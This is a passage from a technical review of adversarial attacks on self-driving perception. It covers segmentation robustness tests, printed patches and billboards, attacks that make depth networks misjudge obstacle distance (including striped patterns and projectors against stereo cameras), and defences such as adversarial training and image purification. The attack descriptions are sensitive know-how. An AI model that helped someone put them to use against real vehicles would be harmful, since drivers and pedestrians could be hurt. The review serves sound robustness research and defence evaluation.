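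SEA keeps the most damaging attack result for each image. Choosing that result is simple for pixel accuracy, but mIoU is computed over the pixels of all the images together, so the most damaging choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Croce and colleagues start with the results of the attack that lowers mIoU the most on its own, then swap in results from other attacks, image by image, until the mIoU stops falling.

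The difference can be large. One of their own networks kept an mIoU of 47.3% under CosPGD at 8/255 and 41.4% under SegPGD, but only 34.6% under SEA. At 12/255, the scores were 26.4%, 15.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

In 2024, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further. They were suspicious of the published robust networks because these did almost as well on clean images as ordinary ones, whereas robustness in classification usually costs clean accuracy. They tested 22 adversarially trained networks with ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the worst result for each image. The set contained:

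- four attacks from SEA
- two new attacks, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which replace PGD's fixed steps with an optimiser that adapts them
- four attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, which the researchers then shrank to fit the budget where necessary

Every network trained on half clean and half attacked images failed completely under attack. A PSPNet trained with DDC-AT had an mIoU of 63.9% on clean Cityscapes images and 0.01% on attacked ones. One trained on SegPGD attacks fell from 59.7% to 0.01%. On VOC, the creators of SegPGD training had reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 under 100 steps of SegPGD. The version Halmosi and colleagues tested scored 0.02%. They had retrained it with the creators' code because the original network was not public.

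Testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable network look robust. A DeepLabv3 network trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 49.6% on clean images, calculated for each image and then averaged. DAG, an attack that searches for a small perturbation, reduced this only to 45.3% with its smaller step size, while PAdam-Cos reduced it to 0.6%.

No single attack was best against every network. On two thirds of the Cityscapes images, PAdam-CE did the most damage to a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD attacks, whereas attacks from SEA worked best on most images against the networks by Croce and colleagues. All ten attacks use gradients, so a query attack could find further weaknesses.

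Results can look very different in black-box tests. In *FSPGD* (2025), a black-box attack left a DDC-AT network with an mIoU of 66.1%. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that changes only a few pixels and sees only the network's final labels. Adversarial training, including DDC-AT, helped substantially against it on Cityscapes but hardly at all on VOC. The paper tentatively suggests that the larger Cityscapes images give the attacker more pixels to search. If so, part of the apparent robustness on Cityscapes comes from the difficulty of the search, which an attacker who knows the network does not face.

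### A vanished pedestrian and three scores

The networks trained only on attacked images did keep some accuracy, but how much depends on which score is used. For example, two street images might each have 100,000 pixels, half of them road. The first has a nearby pedestrian of 9,000 pixels, the second has a distant one of 1,000, and the remaining pixels in both are buildings. The network labels everything correctly until an attack makes it label the distant pedestrian as road.

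- **Pixel accuracy** is the fraction of all pixels with the right label. It falls from 100% to 99.5%.
- **Dataset mIoU**, the usual score, pools each class's pixels over both images. The IoU for pedestrians is 9,000/10,000 = 0.90, for road 100,000/101,000 = 0.99 and for buildings 1, which average 0.96.
- **Image-wise mIoU** calculates the mIoU of each image separately and averages the results. The first image scores 1. In the second, pedestrians score 0, road 0.98 and buildings 1, which average 0.66. The overall score is 0.83.

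One of the two pedestrians is no longer visible to the planner, but only image-wise mIoU falls sharply. Halmosi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it alongside the other two metrics.

The table shows their results for two of the strongest networks at 8/255. The VOC network is a UPerNet by Croce and colleagues, and the Cityscapes network is a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD attacks. The attacks reduce the matching ordinary networks' scores to 0%, so the recovered share is the adversarially trained network's score under attack divided by the ordinary network's clean score.

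| Dataset and score | Ordinary network, clean | Trained network, clean | Trained network, attacked | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, pixel accuracy | 93.1% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 77% |
| VOC, dataset mIoU | 72.5% | 72.1% | 32.8% | 45% |
| VOC, image-wise mIoU | 73.3% | 74.1% | 13.2% | 18% |
| Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | 93.1% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 75% |
| Cityscapes, dataset mIoU | 66.3% | 31.2% | 20.3% | 31% |
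| Cityscapes, image-wise mIoU | 52.6% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 43% |

Both networks would meet a 75% recovery target if recovery were measured by pixel accuracy, but would miss it by a wide margin under either version of mIoU.

On VOC, the gap between dataset mIoU and image-wise mIoU comes from small objects. Halmosi and colleagues found that, under attack, the network still segmented most of a large bird but missed small ones completely. They conclude that it had learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. It also protected the background, which makes up 74% of the pixels in VOC's validation images. Its accuracy under attack was 71.8% over all pixels, but 53.0% when background pixels were excluded.

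The Cityscapes network shows the opposite pattern, with a higher image-wise score, so these results don't establish that it loses small objects in particular. Its main weakness is low accuracy on clean images, where dataset mIoU falls by more than half. Using its own clean score of 31.2% as the baseline would make it appear to recover 65% of the loss instead of 31%.

### Training that survives strong attacks

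Croce and colleagues started from a backbone that was already adversarially trained on ImageNet, as Li and colleagues did for object detection. They then trained the whole segmentation network only on attacked images, using five PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. An ordinary version of this UPerNet had a clean mIoU of 77.2% on VOC, and a budget of just 1/255 reduced it to 0.6%. The trained network scored 75.2% on clean images and did as follows under SEA:

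| Budget | mIoU under SEA | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.9% | 84% |
| 8/255 | 34.6% | about 45% |
| 12/255 | 5.5% | about 7% |

The 84% recovery is the highest in segmentation to have held up against a strong set of attacks, but it was measured on everyday photographs, at half the usual perturbation budget (4/255), and in dataset mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues tested only at 8/255, so it is unclear how many small objects the network loses at 4/255. The method also did worse on ADE20K, a more difficult dataset, where a UPerNet scored 31.7% on clean images, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

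The robust backbone mostly saved training time. Croce and colleagues needed 300 passes through the VOC training data to reach 64.8% at 4/255 from an ordinary backbone, compared with 50 from the robust one. With only two PGD steps and 50 passes, mIoU was 60.8% from the robust backbone and 0.1% from the ordinary one. Training too briefly from an ordinary backbone may therefore produce no robustness, even when every training image is attacked.

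More recent work reports better results on Cityscapes, but with weaker tests. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates training images with an attack called EroSeg. It starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at each step, to 0.91, 0.96 and so on. The idea is that segmentation networks use neighbouring pixels to correct local errors, so errors should spread outward from the least confident pixels. TsallisPGD uses the opposite order, from confident pixels to less confident ones, and no published comparison shows which is better.

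These are the mIoU scores of a DeepLabv3 network on Cityscapes at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1% | 13.7% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| On PGD attacks, 7 steps | 46.7% | 40.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| On EroSeg attacks, 7 steps | 50.9% | 43.3% | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| Recovered share, EroSeg | | 64% | 52% | 41% |

EroSeg improves on plain PGD training in every column, including on clean images. But the recovered share drops from 52% to 41% when the test attack has 20 steps instead of 10, so 10 steps were too few and 20 may be as well. Song and colleagues did not use SEA or a similar set of attacks. EroSeg's training combines a loss on clean images with one on attacked images, and Halmosi and colleagues found no robustness in networks trained on an even mixture of the two. The 41% is therefore best treated as an upper limit until someone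 repeats the test with stronger attacks.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection networks, compares published results for robust segmentation and concludes that it still falls significantly short of real reliability.

Other kinds of defence need equally hard tests. LightPure cleans the image before segmentation. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had tested this approach only with limited attacks, and that stronger attacks had broken similar defences for classifiers. A system can also check whether segmentation disagrees with another task, such as depth estimation, but Halmosi and colleagues note that an attacker can try to fool several tasks at once. Certified segmentation avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every attack within the stated limit.

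### Patches and billboards

Perturbing the whole image requires access to the car's camera data. Rossolini (2025) argues in *Towards Trustworthy AI* that this makes such attacks more useful for studying the worst case than for representing a realistic threat. An attacker with that access could do more damage with less effort, for example by inserting invalid pixel values. Rossolini considers printed patches and billboards the more realistic danger.

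Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues designed such a billboard in the CARLA simulator, optimising the pattern for one place. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes their work as one of few physical attacks on segmentation. Evidence that these patterns still work when printed also comes from outside driving. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) optimised a patch in simulation, printed it, and made a network label a real cylinder as a cube.

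A patch on a billboard is dangerous mainly because it can change labels elsewhere in the image, such as those of a pedestrian on the road. This can happen because the network uses the surroundings of each pixel to choose its label. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) measured this spread on Cityscapes in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*. They attacked a small square in the centre of each image and calculated pixel accuracy only for the pixels outside it. They limited the changes inside the square to 16/255 or 32/255, which is much fainter than a printed patch can be, but the changes did not have to survive printing or a change of viewpoint.

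The 14 networks in the study had no special training against attacks. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, one transformer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25% at 16/255 and to 17% at 32/255. Convolutional networks such as DeepLabv3 were much more robust. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a convolutional layer combines information from a small neighbourhood, while a transformer's attention can relate every part of the image to every other part. PSPNet, a convolutional network that also gathers information from the whole image, lost a lot of accuracy when the square was 200 by 200 pixels.

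These figures combine the results of three attacks on the same square, so no single patch causes all of the errors. The researchers ran one attack, removed the pixels whose labels it had changed from the target, and ran the next attack on the rest. They counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three attacks had changed its label. This again avoids targeting pixels that are already wrong, and it shows which parts of the image an attacker can reach. With a 200-pixel square at 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of the transformers' accuracy outside the square, and five attacks combined removed about 95%. The 60% figure is closer to what a car would face from one patch.

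Moving the square from the centre to the bottom-left corner made little difference to the transformers, so an attacker would not need to place a patch in the middle of the car's view. The corner position weakened the attack more on some convolutional networks, though only by about 5 or 6 percentage points on PSPNet and one version of BiSeNet.

The ranking reversed under ordinary disturbances. With strong random noise added to half of each image, the transformer SegFormer-B1 kept 78% accuracy in the untouched half and 42% in the noisy half, while PSPNet kept 60% and 16%. Choosing a network for its performance in bad conditions could therefore make a car more vulnerable to patches.

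Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of a transformer and a convolutional network by averaging their outputs. They attacked the combined system directly. With a suitable weighting, it kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to the attack and made noticeably fewer errors under noise than that network alone, without losing clean accuracy. However, the car has to run two networks on every image.

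## Depth estimation under attack

Depth error has no upper limit, whereas an attack on a detector or a segmentation network can at worst reduce its score to zero. For example, an attack can make a van 7 metres ahead appear 15, 30 or 60 metres away. The attack method depends on whether the car estimates distance from one camera or two.

### Distance from one image

An object's height in a single image does not determine its distance. A 0.85-metre child 10 metres away looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult 20 metres away. The position of their feet on the road can show who is closer. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and its focal length, a measure of how strongly the lens magnifies, is 1,000 pixels. The child's feet then appear 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 10 = 150 pixels below the horizon, and the adult's only 75. The network can learn similar rules from thousands of street scenes without anyone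 programming them in.

*Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined which pixels most affect the estimates of eight depth networks, three convolutional and five transformers. It calculated the gradient of an object's estimated depth with respect to every pixel. In all eight networks, pixels on the road near the object strongly influenced its estimated depth.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the road helps a model estimate depth. Its edges converge towards the horizon, which reveals the perspective of the scene. A lane also keeps the same real width along its length, so it provides a scale for anything standing on it. An attacker could therefore change a pedestrian's estimated distance without touching the pedestrian.

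### Distance from two images

With two cameras side by side, an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. This shift, the disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away. *DepthWorld* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the standard formula:

z = f × b ÷ d

Here z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. A spacing of 0.3 metres is common in self-driving cars, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, f × b is 300, so a pedestrian 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels.

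A one-pixel error matters more at long range. If the software measures 29 pixels instead of 30, it places the pedestrian at 10.3 metres instead of 10. If it measures 5 instead of 6, it places a house at 60 metres instead of 50. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that precision falls with the square of the distance. Mounting the cameras farther apart improves precision, but leaves more points visible to only one camera.

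The formula works only if the software finds the same point in both images. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the classic methods for finding this match. Block matching takes a small window around a pixel in the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image, and picks the position where the brightness differs least. Semi-global matching also favours smooth changes in disparity between neighbouring pixels. Stereo networks compare learned features instead of raw brightness.

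A repeating pattern can defeat this search because several positions match almost equally well. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s)

C is the mismatch for pixel x at disparity d, s is the width in pixels after which the pattern repeats, and n is any whole number. Suppose the pedestrian at 10 metres carries a striped board whose stripes repeat every 15 pixels:

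| Match | Disparity | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe too few | 15 pixels | 20 m |
| Correct | 30 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe too many | 45 pixels | 6.7 m |

At 36 km/h, the car reaches the pedestrian in one second. The first of these wrong matches would make the planner calculate two seconds instead, and the other could make the car brake too early.

### Attacks on a single camera

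*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) presents what it describes as the first attack on single-camera depth estimation in real scenes. The attack uses a printed patch designed to change the estimated depth only around it.

Two years later, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, optimised a small patch to increase the estimated distance of a whole vehicle, including the parts that the patch doesn't cover. Their method also finds the most sensitive position for the patch and makes the pattern look like rust or dirt. On Monodepth2, a widely used depth network, a patch covering a ninth of the vehicle's rear shifted the estimated distance of 65% of the vehicle's pixels by at least 10 metres. Without the whole-vehicle aim and the search for a position, the figure was 23%.

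They placed objects 7 metres from the camera in 100 KITTI scenes, because 7 metres is the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h). These were the mean errors:

| Object | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16.8 m | 15.2 m | 6.3 m |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 m | 13.2 m | 10.2 m |
| Traffic barrier | 8.3 m | 4.5 m | 3.6 m |

In the field tests, Cheng and colleagues attached a printed patch to a real vehicle and filmed it on three routes. The patch raised the mean depth error from 0.64 to 7.77 metres. They then converted the depth estimates into 3D points, like the output of a laser scanner, and ran a 3D object detector on them. The detector found the vehicle in 90.70% of frames without the patch and 5.16% with it. The attack targeted only the depth estimation, and the detector failed because the points it received were in the wrong places.

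Errors in the digital tests were also larger at shorter distances, where the car has the least time to correct them. The mean error stayed above 3 metres at distances from 7 to 35 metres. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) later optimised the shape of the patch as well. It reports that a patch covering the same share of the area, one ninth, caused an average error of 18 metres and affected over 98% of the target car.

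A flat patch on the rear loses its effect when the camera sees the car from the side. 3D Depth Fool, by Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, instead covers the whole vehicle with a repeated texture, which they optimised under simulated rain, fog and strong light. They tested it in the CARLA simulator from all sides:

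| Network | Error with ordinary paint | Error with the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 m | 12.75 m |
| DepthHints | 1.12 m | 10.31 m |
| Manydepth | 0.82 m | 6.78 m |
| Robustdepth | 0.13 m | 2.24 m |

Robustdepth was trained on simulated bad weather, which seems to have partly protected it against the attack too. Its error under attack was by far the smallest, although it grew 17-fold, compared with 10-fold for Monodepth2. The evidence on printed textures is weaker, because the test in which Monodepth2's error exceeded 10 metres used a 1:24 scale model car.

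Liu and colleagues used their finding about roads to design an attack that does not alter the obstacle. They optimised a patch that looks like an ordinary road marking and lies on the road between the car and the obstacle. During optimisation, they inserted different cars, pedestrians and roadblocks so that the patch also works on obstacles the attacker has never seen. They also hid random parts of the patch to simulate fallen leaves. The patch could affect every passing car that uses the network, but the attacker needs full knowledge of that network to design it.

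Liu and colleagues report a mean relative shift ratio of about 1.5 over the eight networks. If this is the change in depth divided by the original estimate, an obstacle 10 metres away would appear to be 25 metres away. This conversion to metres is rough because they treat the networks' outputs as relative depths.

### Training without true distances

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for every attacked image. Many single-camera depth networks train without true distances, since collecting them requires a laser scanner. They learn from pairs of images taken from slightly different positions. The network estimates depth in the first image, and the computer calculates from this estimate where each point should appear in the second. It then copies the colours at those positions to rebuild the first image. A wrong depth puts parts of the rebuilt image in the wrong place, and training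 reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) turned this check into a defence. Each training round has five steps:

1. Paste a photograph of a car into both images of a street, 5 to 10 metres away, with the correct shift between the two.
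2. Change up to a tenth of the car's pixels in the first image, by any amount, to make the car seem as far away as possible.
3. Let the network estimate depth from the attacked image.
4. Use this estimate to rebuild the clean first image from the clean second one.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the clean original.

With the cameras from the stereo example, a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If the attack makes it appear 20 metres away, the computer uses a shift of only 15 pixels and reconstructs the car in the wrong place. The network therefore receives a penalty even without being given the car's true distance.

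The table shows the mean errors for Monodepth2 before and after this training. The PGD budgets are converted from a scale of 0 to 1, and the recovered shares are calculated from the published errors. The Square Attack result comes from the work's extension, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024).

| Attack on the car | Before | After | Recovered share |
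|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to 1/10 of the pixels | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 96% |
| Any change to 1/3 of the pixels | 9.99 m | 0.52 m | 95% |
| Patch on 1/10 of the car | 2.71 m | 0.39 m | 86% |
| PGD, about 26/255 | 11.68 m | 1.53 m | 87% |
| PGD, 51/255 | 17.10 m | 3.46 m | 80% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 0.92 m | 0.42 m | 54% |

Cheng and colleagues computed the white-box attacks separately for each network instead of reusing attacks made for the undefended one. The attacks may still have missed the worst case. With a budget of about 26/255, plain PGD caused an error of 1.53 metres in the trained network, but APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack and usually the stronger attack, caused an error of only 0.93 metres.

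Cheng and colleagues compared each network's estimate under attack with its own estimate for the same scene without the attack. The clean error is zero by definition, and an error of 0.25 metres doesn't mean that the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true distance. Measured against the true distances in KITTI, the mean error on clean images was 2.13 metres before the training and 2.16 metres after it, so the defence barely reduced clean accuracy.

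The researchers also tried training the network to reproduce the original network's estimates on clean images, which left an error of 0.94 metres when a tenth of the pixels were attacked. Even training on true distances left an error of 0.75 metres. A third method, which trained the network to represent clean and attacked images similarly, left an error of 1.75 metres and raised the error on clean images to 3.22 metres. Rebuilding the image worked best, perhaps because these networks originally learn depth that way.

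The most important weakness is that the recovered share is lower for objects that the network did not train on. Cheng and colleagues trained the network on a black SUV. Under the same attack, the recovered share was 96% for this SUV, 85% for a blue saloon, 75% for a grey SUV, 67% for a white saloon and 64% for a traffic barrier. A project with a 75% target could therefore pass or fail depending on which vehicle it tested. Training on more kinds of objects might close this gap. The comparison doesn't include pedestrians.

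Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and gave more protection, especially against strong attacks, but increased the error on unattacked images to 2.47 metres. In a road test with a patch on a moving car, the original network's depth map had a hole where the car should have been, and the trained network filled it. The researchers show this in images and a video but give no error in metres for the test.

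### Attacks on stereo cameras

With two cameras, software can calculate distance by matching points between the images instead of inferring it from familiar sizes and road markings, but an attacker can interfere with the matching. *DoubleStar* (2021) uses two projectors aimed at the cameras to make the software match a light source in one image with a different source in the other. This mismatch makes a false obstacle appear close to the car. Changing the distance between the projectors changes how far away the obstacle appears.

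Printed patterns can work too, but simply repeating a texture is not always enough. Xing and colleagues found that textures which fooled stereo networks digitally did poorly in physical tests when simply repeated. In one example, a network estimated that a repeated patch was 7.1 metres away when the true distance was 7 metres, so they also optimised the intervals in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* searches for effective types of pattern rather than adjusting individual pixels. Its most effective patches combined repeated blocks, many gaps and sharp detail, and the researchers tested them with cameras on a ground vehicle.

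*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) extends the attack to a texture that covers a whole car and makes the car's estimated depth blend into the background. In tests with a complete set of driving software, the attack led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can finely control the estimated distance of a real obstacle using simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. When several matches between the images are almost equally good, small differences from these steps can decide which one the software chooses. This may explain why their patterns worked when the plain repeated patches in *DepthVanish* had failed.

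The attack affected two standard matching algorithms, three stereo networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. It also worked on two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

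A small pattern can be enough to cause the error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the error can also occur naturally, for example with the regular stripes of a fence. A defence against the attack could therefore also prevent accidental errors.

### Defences for stereo matching

Existing defences failed against these patterns, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed one that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false distances while the system is running. For conventional algorithms, a software change detects repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, the researchers modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defence in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's account does not include a figure for the remaining error, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the defence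 recovers.

Cheng, Wu and Healey (2022) proposed an earlier defence in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, which questioned whether stereo networks really learn to match points. Their method compares the images using the census transform instead of learned features, so an attacker can no longer exploit those features. The transform records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, and this record stays the same when overall brightness changes. However, the record repeats wherever the pattern repeats, so the census transform alone can't identify which stripe is the right match.

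Other recent methods use a single-image estimate to correct the stereo one. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 200,000 images of illusions, such as flat pictures that seem to have depth. The illusions fooled both single-camera and stereo networks. Their system uses a vision-language model's general knowledge about images and text to choose the more reliable of the two estimates in each case. This improved accuracy on the illusions, but an attacker who knows the system could try to fool both estimates or the model that chooses between them.

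Un-ViTAStereo uses single-image depth only during training. As the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Зрение без лидара* (2026), a single-image network estimates which objects are nearer, and the training keeps the stereo estimates that agree with it. The estimates kept at neighbouring points then help to correct the others. Its developers designed it for smooth walls and repeating structures, where ordinary matching fails, so it might also help against striped patterns, but this can't be counted as recovery from attacks until someone has tested it against them.

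### Why depth recovery is hard to state

The recovered share can be used for depth if the subtractions are reversed, because lower error is better. However, it depends heavily on how large an error the attack causes in the undefended network, and that error can keep growing unless the software caps the depth estimate. In the results for Monodepth2, training recovered 80% of the loss under the strongest PGD attack and 54% under Square Attack, but the remaining error was 3.46 metres under PGD and only 0.42 metres under Square Attack. With a 75% target, the PGD result would pass and the safer Square Attack result would fail.

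A metre also matters more at close range. Suppose an attack adds 6 metres to the estimated distances of two cars, one 7 metres away and the other 35. One defence corrects only the near car, and another corrects only the far one:

| Defence | Recovered share, error in metres | Recovered share, relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the near car | 50% | 83% |
| Corrects the far car | 50% | 17% |

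The defences look equally good when error is measured in metres, although the second leaves a car at 7 metres appearing to be at 13. Relative error reflects the difference much better. It still ignores whether the estimate is too far, which makes the car brake too late, or too close, which makes it brake for no reason. The error is also limited in only one direction, because an obstacle at 7 metres can appear at most 7 metres too close but any distance too far.

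Researchers can bound the error by measuring the fraction of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference. For Monodepth2 under the strongest PGD attack, this fraction rose from 23% to 69% after training. The reference was the network's own clean estimate, so the clean score is 100%, and training recovered 46 of the 77 percentage points lost to the attack, or 60%. Measured by error in metres, the recovery in the same test was 80%. However, the pixel score doesn't reflect the size of errors beyond the 1.25 limit, so placing an obstacle at 13 metres when it is 10 metres away counts the same as placing it at 60.

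Averaging over the whole image can also hide the attack. If a car fills 5% of the image and the attack shifts it by 10 metres, the mean error rises by only half a metre. A depth target should therefore limit the error for individual objects at stated distances, in addition to any percentage. For example, a project could require that a vehicle 7 metres ahead never appear more than 1 metre too far away under the chosen attacks, and allow a larger error at 35 metres.

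## Removing the attack from the image

Purification cleans each image before the perception network receives it. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't change the network, so developers can add a purifier to a detector or segmentation network they have already trained. Purifiers for faint perturbations process the whole image, while those for patches search for a suspicious area and fill it in. Researchers have reported recoveries of 75% or more with both types, but often against attackers who did not know about the purifier.

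### Hiding the attack in noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from pictures, and many AI image generators work this way. DiffPure, the defence in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses such a model to clean attacked images. It first adds random noise:

x_noisy = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. The number a is 1 without noise and shrinks toward 0 as the noise increases. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule of up to 1,000 noise steps. After 100 of them, a is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise then has a typical size of about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale, five times a perturbation of 8. The noisy attacked image is therefore almost the same as a noisy clean one, and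 the model should turn both into similar pictures. A nearby pedestrian remains visible because the shape extends over many pixels, while the noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel.

Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the scene. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added more noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth it out, so the output differs from the original image. This smoothing could also erase a distant pedestrian only a few pixels wide.

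The DiffPure paper reports that the method's many denoising steps make it too slow for real-time tasks, and that it cannot defend against changes in colour.

### LightPure: thresholds and a small network

GuardAI researchers designed LightPure for cars. It does not use diffusion, unlike the purifier of the same name for mobile devices, described in *LightPure* (2024). The car system relies on the idea that faint perturbations mostly disturb fine detail. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* supports this idea, finding that finer detail tends to be damaged more.

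Pikoulis and colleagues describe the method as a search for the image X that minimises:

½‖X_attacked − X‖² + λR(X) + γQ(X)

The first term keeps X close to the camera image, so that the purifier does not invent content. R is a learned measure of how natural the detail looks, and Q penalises fine detail in general. The weights λ and γ set the balance between the three. LightPure approaches the minimum in rounds of three steps:

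1. Average the attacked image with the two cleaned versions from the previous round. If a pixel has the values 128, 122 and 120 in these images and all three count equally, the result is 123.3.
2. Make one cleaned version of this average by wavelet thresholding.
3. Make the other with a small convolutional network that restores edges and textures.

A wavelet transform splits an image into broad structure and detail at several scales. In the simplest version, it replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference. Thresholding moves the half-difference toward zero by a fixed amount, here 7, and erases it if it is smaller than that:

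| Two neighbouring pixels | Average | Half-difference | After thresholding | Cleaned pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, 100 and 100, attacked to 106 and 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Edge of a pedestrian, 140 and 60 | 100 | 40 | 33 | 133 and 67 |
| Road, 100 and 100, attacked to 108 and 108 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 108 and 108 |

Thresholding removes the first attack completely, but it also weakens the pedestrian's edge, so LightPure needs the small network. The second attack survives because it shifts both pixel values in the same direction. LightPure repeats the operation at coarser scales, which removes some of these smoother changes, but a broad enough change looks like ordinary image content.

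The developers build a fixed number of rounds into one network, which adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count of the segmentation network it protects. They tested it on BDD100K with YOLOP, which segments the drivable area and lane lines, under PGD attacks with increasing budgets. mIoU rose by up to 167% for the drivable area and 27% for lane lines (see the section on recovery targets). In the best case, the defended mIoU was 2.67 times the attacked mIoU, which must have been below 0.38 because mIoU cannot exceed 1. The recovered share cannot be calculated from these gains alone.

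LightPure's clearest advantage is its speed. It processes 17 images per second, so a car at 36 km/h travels about 0.6 metres between images. DiffPure and a one-step diffusion purifier also restored accuracy in the same comparison, but they needed hundreds of millions of parameters and ran several orders of magnitude slower.

### Finding a patch and filling it in

Whole-image purifiers are poorly suited to patches. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *NAPPure* that existing purifiers assume an attack that adds small values to the pixels, and work much less well against occlusion, blur and distortion. A patch replaces the pixels it covers. If the noise a purifier adds is mild enough to preserve a pedestrian, it will usually preserve the patch too.

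*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) looks for the patch's effect inside the detector. An early layer of a convolutional network produces a map of activations, and a patch tends to make some of them unusually high. A fixed threshold would miss some patches and flag harmless objects, so Saliuitl uses 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the highest activation in the image. At each one, it counts the points above the threshold, groups them into clusters, and measures how tightly packed the clusters are.

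As the threshold rises, the number of points in an ordinary street scene might fall from 400 to 20, while a patch might leave a dense cluster of 150. A small network learns to recognise such patterns from 80 numbers, four for each threshold. If it detects no attack, the system keeps the detector's original output.

If Saliuitl detects a patch, it masks the areas with the strongest activations, fills them in smoothly from the surrounding pixels, and runs the detector again. It adds any newly found objects to the output, lowers the threshold and repeats. The masked area grows each time, and the process stops once the mask would cover half the image. Saliuitl therefore does not need to be given the number or shape of the patches in advance.

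SaliSAM, GuardAI's method, needs no training of its own. It also uses several activation thresholds to find the patch's rough location, but then outlines every region in the image with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. It fills in the regions that overlap strongly with that location. This should follow the patch's edge more precisely and leave more of the scene intact.

Both groups tested their methods with YOLOv2, an old detector, on the INRIA photographs of people and on Pascal VOC. Each cell gives the recovery rate first and then the lost prediction rate. Pikoulis and colleagues also reran Saliuitl:

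| Patches | Saliuitl, original test | Saliuitl, GuardAI's rerun | SaliSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 59.1%, 1.5% | 78.1%, 0% | 85.8%, 1.0% |
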